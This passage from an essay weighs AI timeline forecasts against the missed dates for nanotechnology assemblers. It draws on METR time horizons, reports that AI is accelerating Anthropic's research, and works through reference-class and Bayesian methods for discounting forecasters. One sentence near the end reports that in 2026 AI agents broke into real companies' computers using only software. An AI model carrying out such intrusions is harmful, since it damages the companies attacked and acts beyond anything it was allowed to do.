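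Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource carefully. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative sample of people. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because METR has found similar exponential trends outside its original tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the horizons differed greatly and much of the data was less reliable.

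A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Even 80% isn't high if nobody checks the work, since an agent with that success rate would complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, it will reach 12 hours after a little more than three doublings, or in about fifteen months. But between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4, though the uncertainty is large enough that the difference could be chance.

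Ramez Naam makes a stronger case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from real work. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how often agents complete internal research tasks. Naam uses these to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is widening, because agents are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

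OpenAI's figures support him on reliability but also show rapid progress. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only four numbers, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of tasks they cover. It suggests that the agents improved greatly at long tasks they used to fail, but much less at doing short tasks reliably.

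A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates continues. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If agents' 80% horizon at real work doubled every five months, it would reach today's benchmark estimate in about two years. At the slower rate, where it grew by less than a third in seven months, it would take nearly eight years.

Research also requires judgment about which questions to ask and which answers to believe. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample. Agents that can do all the engineering would be useful to a scientist who supplies the judgment, but they would not replace the scientist.

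METR found the same weakness in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the results. A computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research question was worth asking.

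Judgment may therefore improve more slowly than coding, or it may improve as a side effect of training on other things. Nobody has measured judgment for long enough to know which. Forecasters predicting when AI will replace researchers have a good trend for part of the job and almost none for the rest, while those who predicted assemblers had no trend for any part of the machine.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

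The AI counterpart of an assembler that builds assemblers is AI that does the research needed to build better AI, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement and have now tried to measure an early stage of it.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace. The shortfall was small, so these statements count less against the more dramatic forecasts than they seemed to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

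METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

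METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Both findings could be true, because spending can rise without larger training runs.

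Few people can settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. That may be a good reason to keep them secret, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, which is stronger evidence than a company's own claim but weaker than published data.

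Anthropic's staff believe the effect is much larger than twofold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating the benefit, or they may do some parts of their work twelve times as fast and then wait for computers, experiments or colleagues. METR reported no sign of serious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

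Even a real doubling would not show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, and the resulting better models add half as much speed as the first gain did. If each later gain is also half the one before, the gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 times the original pace, and research levels off at three times that pace. If each later gain is at least as large as the one before, the pace keeps rising until something else stops it. One year at double speed is consistent with either outcome. People also still direct the work at Anthropic, so the closest comparison is a machine that helps chemists build the next machine, not one that copies itself.

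The report still changed some forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more concrete evidence. Most people who worry about such risks still think they are more likely a few years away than a few months.

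The surprise was that AI progressed faster than expected, whereas assemblers progressed more slowly than forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Evidence that progress is faster than informed people expected is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

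### What happens if the vision fails?

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* instead compares the two fields to examine what happens to a technology when the picture used to promote it to the public turns out to be wrong. For nanotechnology, that picture was a tiny machine placing atoms one by one. Its author studied nanotechnology in India, began as a supporter of Drexler and reluctantly came to agree with much of Smalley's critique.

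The essay argues that nanotechnology survived because its useful products never depended on the promise of molecular assemblers. A company could sell a better television without promising an assembler, and could stop using the word "nano" when it became embarrassing. The author's former nanotechnology department is now a department of metallurgical and materials engineering. Decades of steady government funding also gave researchers time to develop products very different from those originally promised.

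The author thinks it will be harder to separate the product from the promise in AI than it was in nanotechnology. The promise of a machine that thinks like a person goes back to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. A chatbot's fluent conversation makes that promise convincing and is also the product being sold. AI funding is mostly private and at least ten times as large as nanotechnology's was, so investors may want returns sooner than governments did. If people stop believing in human-like AI, the author expects a "violent repricing event", even though the technology might still work.

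The argument about money is stronger than the argument about language. People have relabelled AI before, as the essay's own example of chess shows. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people stopped thinking of chess programs as intelligent, but the programs kept improving and people kept using them. A company could likewise sell a coding agent as programming software without mentioning human-level intelligence. But the company would find it harder to explain to investors why it had built data centres for a much larger market.

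This is a useful warning for someone deciding whether to invest in AI, but it has little bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. Investors could lose heavily on a technology that later does everything they hoped, or profit greatly from one that never replaces a single profession. In 2002 the US standards agency NIST projected that the nanotechnology market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015. Whether it did depends largely on whether computer chips count as nanotechnology, but the assembler forecasts were just as wrong either way.

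### Which AI claims resemble the assembler forecasts?

Some "AI timelines" extend a trend in something that already works, while others depend on several things that nobody has built. People often discuss them as if they were all forecasts of the same event.

| Claim | What exists in 2026 | What still has to happen | Resemblance to the assembler forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's models will do longer tasks of the kind METR sets | Working models and seven years of measurements | More of the same | Slight |
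| Agents will reliably do most well-specified computer work | Agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Much better reliability | Limited |
| AI will do most jobs and transform the economy | Products that many people pay for | Better judgment, knowledge of each workplace and, for many jobs, physical skill | Considerable |
| AI research will sustain itself and accelerate | A speed-up of about two at one company, with most of the key evidence secret | AI that can direct the research, with gains that don't shrink | Considerable |
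| Superintelligence will build assemblers | Designed proteins and a few reactions at a microscope tip | Both the superintelligence and the assembler | Very close |

A forecast about next year's models is more like a chipmaker's plan for its next generation of chips than like anything Drexler predicted. It can still fail, for example if METR's tests stop distinguishing good models from better ones or a laboratory holds a model back. But the missed dates for assemblers give almost no reason to expect such a failure.

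Forecasts of reliable agents are slightly more doubtful, since reliability at real work may be growing slowly, but forecasters can at least track it from month to month. Progress also varies with the type of work. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. A forecast for a particular kind of work should use the record for that work, not an average across all kinds.

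The forecasts about jobs and self-sustaining research require a larger step. Suppose a forecaster expects METR's horizon to grow from 16 hours to a working month, or about 160 hours. That takes a little more than three doublings, or about fifteen months at the recent pace. If the forecaster adds that AI will then be able to do any job, that claim doesn't follow from the trend. It relies on the belief that an AI that can be trusted with a month of programming can be trusted with anything else. Yudkowsky made a similar leap in 1999 when he predicted a date for nanotechnology from a list of impressive laboratory results.

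These forecasts still have more support than the assembler dates did. Agents already do part of the research that produces the next agents, but no microscope tip has made a part for another. Paying customers test AI at real jobs every day, and their experience will gradually show how much the benchmarks leave out. The forecaster's dates deserve the most suspicion when they depend on a threshold, such as a particular horizon, after which everything is supposed to change at once.

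A forecast that superintelligence will build assemblers includes the old assembler forecast, so it can't be more probable than that forecast or the forecast that superintelligence will arrive. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 30% chance of building assemblers within five years of arriving, should put the chance of both at 15%. The 30% estimate needs separate evidence, which trends in AI benchmarks don't provide.

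Greater intelligence would probably help, as deep learning has already helped with protein design. If assemblers are possible at all, a superintelligence might find a route to them that no chemist has thought of. But it would still have to learn which reactions work, and CBN's researchers needed hundreds of attempts to measure how reliably a few of them work. If the work would take people another century without AI, an AI that made it ten times as fast would shorten that to ten years.

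Not all forecasts of danger from AI depend on this last step. Cotra fears that AI systems could "very quickly develop novel weapons", but those weapons need not be assemblers. In 2026, agents broke into real companies' computers using only software, so a forecaster can warn about such attacks without predicting anything about chemistry.

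## How large should the discount be?

A forecast in 2026 that AI will be able to do almost any job by 2036 belongs to many reference classes. It predicts human-level AI, as people have done since the 1950s. It predicts a technology that would transform society, and few of those have ever arrived. It may extend a measured trend. If its author once expected assemblers by 2010, it also comes from someone who has been badly wrong about a date. These classes have different base rates, and nothing in the forecast shows which one to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

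A narrower class, such as forecasts of human-level AI based on a measured trend and made by people who had been wrong about assemblers, describes the case more closely. But hardly any of these forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so the class has no useful base rate.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nobody can escape the problem by changing what they mean by probability. People who think of a probability as a frequency have to say which cases to count, while people who think of it as a degree of belief have to say which facts to base it on, and different facts give different answers.

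The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued over how to apply this to AI. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and infers from the timing of those revolutions that another may be due. Yudkowsky objects that past cases are a good guide only when they closely resemble the new one, as a student's last essay resembles the next. With something new, each side can pick the class of past cases that suits it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, point out that Kurzweil put AI in another class, alongside the many measures of computing that have improved exponentially. They warn that people who can't identify what such a model assumes can only say whether it feels right.

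In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. He complained that they apply the phrase to counting past cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. His advice is useful here because the methods give different forecasts. Human-level AI by 2036 looks unlikely if we count the years in which nobody has built it, but much more likely if we extend recent trends.

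### What happened to earlier AI forecasts?

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions, dating from the 1950s onwards, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine that could match human thinking. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The data didn't support the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

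This is a good reason to ignore someone who says "twenty years" without explaining why. It is much weaker evidence that AI won't arrive in twenty years. If people always say twenty years and AI eventually arrives, the forecasts made twenty years before will be right, even though they looked just like the ones that failed. Legg's 2009 forecast had an average date 19 years away, well within the usual range, and it is still roughly on course.

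The 95 predictions are also less varied than they seem. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection he studied came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, and a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. The futurists appear to be largely the same people who expected assemblers. A sceptic who cites both the missed assembler dates and the poor record of AI forecasts is therefore counting some people twice.

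Muehlhauser also concluded that people exaggerate how optimistic early AI researchers were. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual jobs, some kinds of problem-solving and work that involves meeting others. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the quotation was made up. The article also claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

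In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first two groups, about three in five respondents, were wrong, but the largest group has not been proved wrong. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs for narrow tasks.

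A predicted event can still happen after a forecast has reached a high lateness ratio, as it did for some of the early optimists. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, a lateness ratio of 4, which is higher than most of the assembler forecasts have reached so far.

### How do long-range forecasts usually turn out?

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a broader class of 423 forecasts on many subjects, made at least ten years ahead in reports published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins counted a forecast of a single year as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year. By this rule, Drexler's 1995 forecast of an assembler by 2015 failed because none had been built by 2021, while Brenner's forecast of 2025 could still succeed if one is built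 by 2034.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for expert opinion. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. The difference between trends and experts is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between experts and guessing could be due to chance.

The trend forecasts and the expert forecasts were about different things, so these figures are weaker support for trusting METR's trend over anyone's intuition than they appear. Half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of population, which changes slowly. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, on topics such as new weapons and general immunisation. Experts might have done just as well on city populations. The results support extending a good trend where one exists, as it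 does for METR's next time horizon but not for when AI will transform the economy.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This doesn't rule out a general discount for optimism, because the comparison requires an arrival date. It therefore leaves out events that haven't happened and covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts. Every assembler forecast would have been excluded. Among the expert forecasts, events arrived on average six years sooner than predicted, but this covers only 19 of 58 forecasts. If most of the events in the other 39 never happened, the experts were too optimistic about those events, even though they were too cautious about the ones that did happen.

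The best-known errors of caution are larger. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later, which gives a lateness ratio of 0.04. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and three years later he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky used both cases in a 2017 essay to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it.

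It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Wright was speaking after a disappointing season of glider tests, and Fermi's 10% may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen. People retell such stories because the forecaster was eminent and the breakthrough was close. Nobody would tell a story about a chemist who correctly said in 1986 that assemblers were more than forty years away. The stories show that experts can be far too cautious, and a list of missed assembler dates shows that forecasters can be too optimistic, but neither shows how often this happens.

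### Who does the grading?

A futurist's record also depends on who grades it. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a project that graded three science-fiction writers' non-fiction predictions about events at least thirty years ahead. Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought this respectable for people who were mostly making casual guesses.

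Those percentages leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting them as failures reduces the scores to 35%, 40% and 28%. Heinlein also got credit for some very safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. Of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear outcome, only one was right.

A stricter grader, who looked at professional futurists and read each prediction literally, rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate and the physicist Michio Kaku's 3%. An associate of Kurzweil's had rated the same list of Kurzweil's predictions 86% accurate. Volunteers graded a different set, which Kurzweil made in 1999, and found his predictions for 2009 about evenly split between true and false. Among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by nearly three to one. Anyone who wants to discount Kurzweil's AI forecasts for his past errors can therefore justify almost any discount,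 depending on which grader they choose.

Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the writers' predictions, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty as probabilities. He has a stake in that conclusion, since he believes AI could make this the most important century in history. The stricter grader accused him of interpreting the evidence too favourably to his own view, and argued, correctly, that attaching a probability to a guess doesn't make it better informed. But a stated probability does make a forecast easier to check later.

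Even a fair grade of past predictions would be hard to apply to a predicted date for AI. These percentages mix bold predictions with dull ones, and being right about videophones is weak evidence of being right about when a machine will do scientific research. The calculations below instead start from stated assumptions that readers can change. All their inputs are illustrative.

### Multiplying the wait

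The simplest discount multiplies the forecaster's expected wait by a lateness ratio. Drexler's 1995 date for the assembler has a ratio of 1.6 so far, and Yudkowsky's 1999 date of 2010 has a ratio of 2.5. If a forecaster with a similar record now expects human-level AI in five years, these ratios lengthen the wait to between 8 and 12.5 years, which moves the expected date from 2031 to between 2034 and 2039.

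These are minimum delays, because the ratios are still growing. If nobody has built an assembler by 2036, Drexler's ratio will be about 2.05, and the same method will stretch a five-year AI forecast to more than ten years. The discount would have grown by more than a quarter even if every AI forecast in the meantime had been accurate.

Other forecasts give very different results. The early shortfall in *AI 2027* corresponds to a ratio of 1.3 to 1.5, which turns five years into 6.5 to 7.5. Simon's chess prediction turns five years into 20. The milestones that ChatGPT reached soon after the 2022 survey of AI researchers had ratios of 0.03 to 0.06, which would turn five years into two to four months, but this is not a reason to expect human-level AI within months. The results differ only because each calculation uses a different earlier forecast.

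Multiplying a forecaster's predicted wait is a reasonable way to correct for that person's habit of being early. It is less suitable for estimating how likely an event is, because it assumes the event will happen and changes only the date.

### Counting the years of failure

Another approach is to ignore the forecasters and consider how long people have been trying. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year.

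The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, using only how often it has risen before. Laplace's rule, applied to AGI, implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson rejected these odds as far too high, because ambitious projects rarely succeed at once, and replaced the 50% with a much lower figure.

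Call the chance of success in the first year 1/m. Each year of failure suggests that the task is harder than it might have been, so after n failed years the chance for the next year falls to 1/(m + n). The chance of failing in that year is (m + n − 1)/(m + n), in the year after it is (m + n)/(m + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for k years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within k years:

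k / (m + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for m is 300, which gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years. Counting from *Engines of Creation* in 1986, people have failed to build an assembler for 40 years, so the chance of one in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (300 + 40 + 10 − 1), or 2.9%. People have failed to build AGI for longer, 70 years, so its chance is slightly lower, at 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%.

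The failed years make little difference to the estimate. Without them, the chance of an assembler in the first ten years would be 3.2%. After forty years without one, the chance for the next ten years is still 2.9%, because someone who expected the work to take centuries has no reason to be surprised by the delay. Davidson similarly concluded that a very low estimate for AI has to come mainly from an initial belief that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

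The result therefore depends on m, and choosing m raises the reference class problem again. Davidson used four classes and considered the evidence from all of them fairly weak. The last column below gives the formula's result for each value, for the ten years to 2036.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
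| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same class: lower limit | Above 1/3,000 | Above 0.3% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the reference class that least resembles AGI. The most relevant class, ambitious technologies, yields both the highest and the lowest figures, which differ by a factor of 24. Even people who agree on the right class can still disagree about the size of the discount, because they can interpret the class's record differently.

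### Years, researchers and computers

Counting calendar years treats a year in which thousands of people work on a problem the same as a year in which hardly anyone does. Davidson also tried counting research effort, giving each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years the same chance of success. He set that chance so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same result as it does when counting calendar years. A faster-growing field gets more chances each year.

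At that rate, a field growing at 11% a year, roughly the growth in AI papers, makes about two and a half ordinary years of progress each calendar year. Its 70 years of failure count as 174, and the next ten count as 25. This raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 5.0%. If total effort on assemblers grows by only 1% a year, each calendar year counts as about a quarter of an ordinary one, and the chance of an assembler within ten years falls from 2.9% to 0.8%. The two chances were almost equal before this adjustment, but AGI is now about six times as likely as an assembler within ten years.

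The 1% is a guess. This method also measures a field's growth rather than its size, so a tiny field that doubles its total effort scores the same as a huge one that does. A few new companies like CBN could considerably improve the figure for assemblers without being close to building one.

Counting computation instead of years separates the two further. In this version, each 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system has the same chance of success. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson estimated a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Counting years gave 4.2%. Davidson meant the $100 million figure to be conservative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than that. Assemblers have no equivalent measure. The nearest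 might be the most atoms anyone has bonded into place in a single pattern, and CBN's largest carbon pattern has 18.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plain-language summary of Davidson's model, called the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. The starting point matters less than this suggests. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises Davidson's estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. But the first-year chance is largely a judgment, as he acknowledges.

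More seriously, the model excludes all evidence about how close anyone is to success. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the AI of the time was far from AGI. In 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI, which combined the different ways of counting, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents the model as useful mainly for checking forecasts built from the details of AI, which may all share the same mistakes. It puts the model's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's 20% probability by 2100. His figures are better used as a starting point, before considering what is known about current AI systems, than as a forecast.

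### Learning from the miss

The remaining calculation uses the missed assembler dates as evidence about the forecasters. Suppose a reader thinks a group is equally likely to be reliable or to habitually predict dates that are too early. Suppose also that a reliable group had a 25% chance of being wrong about assemblers, and a habitually early group a 95% chance. After the miss, the probability that the group is habitually early rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.25), or about 79%.

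The group now predicts transformative AI within ten years. Suppose this forecast has a 50% chance of being right if the group is reliable and a 10% chance if it is habitually early. A reader who considers both possibilities equally likely would give the forecast a 30% chance. Learning about the missed assembler prediction lowers the probability that the group is reliable to 21%. The forecast's chance then falls to 18% (0.21 × 50% + 0.79 × 10%), a drop of 12 percentage points, or about two-fifths.

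This discount applies only to people whose judgment the assembler record reflects. Its size depends heavily on why they missed. If assemblers were late for reasons even a careful forecaster could not have foreseen, a reliable group might have had an 80% chance of missing. The probability that the group is habitually early then rises only to 54%, and the AI forecast falls from 30% to 28%. A reader who blames the delay on hidden difficulties in chemistry should therefore apply a much smaller discount than one who blames wishful thinking.

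Smalley, Birge, Hall, Drexler and Yudkowsky all predicted the same machine, so their five misses are only slightly stronger evidence than one miss. Repeating the calculation for each person would therefore make the discount too large. If five members of the group had failed on five unrelated technologies, the probability that the group is habitually early would be about 99.9%, and its AI forecast would be worth little more than 10%.

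The extra misses add a little evidence because the dates differed. An assembler in 2008 would have made Smalley wrong and Hall nearly right, so the failure of all these dates counts slightly more against the group than a single early failure would. Yudkowsky's miss adds even less, because he partly borrowed his date from Drexler.

### Adding the direct evidence

The reader also knows something about AI itself, such as how quickly systems have improved on measured tasks. Suppose this evidence is five times as likely if transformative AI arrives within ten years as if it arrives later or never. To include it, the reader converts each probability to odds, multiplies by five and converts back. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 15 to 7, or 68%. The discounted probability of 18% becomes 53%.

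The missed assembler dates roughly halve the odds, with or without the direct evidence. A reader who starts at 30% and takes both into account ends up at 53%. Evidence five times as likely in one case as in the other outweighs this miss, but weaker evidence might not. If the evidence were only twice as likely, the reader would end up at 31%, almost exactly where they began.

The direct evidence also raises the chance that the group is reliable. That chance had fallen to 21%, but it recovers to 36% because signs that AI is near are more likely if a group that predicted it is reliable. The forecasters therefore deserve some credit even before transformative AI arrives.

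The factor of five is the easiest number to misuse, because a reader may already have counted the evidence behind it. For example, a reader might give a reliable group's forecast 50% because the group relies on METR's time horizons, which look convincing. The 50% then already includes the trend, so multiplying by five for the same trend counts it twice. The right answer in that case is closer to 18% than to 53%. To avoid this, the reader has to choose the 50% and 10% based only on who made the forecast and how well similar people have done before.

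Related measurements cause the same problem. METR's time horizons and Epoch's Capabilities Index both track progress in mostly the same models. If the reader multiplies the odds by five for each, a probability of 18% becomes 85%. The second measurement adds some evidence because it covers more kinds of task, but its factor should be much closer to one than to five.

A subtler mistake is to count AI's progress twice, first to dismiss the assembler record and then to raise the probability. A reader might argue that the old misses don't matter because AI is improving quickly, and put the forecast back to 30%. Multiplying the odds by five for the same improvement then gives 68% instead of 53%. Ignoring the misses is legitimate if there is a separate reason, for example that the forecaster never had anything to do with nanotechnology.

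Sceptics, too, can double-count by penalising an author twice for one mistake, for example by multiplying a five-year forecast by 2.5 because its author was late on assemblers and then cutting its probability from 30% to 18% for the same reason.
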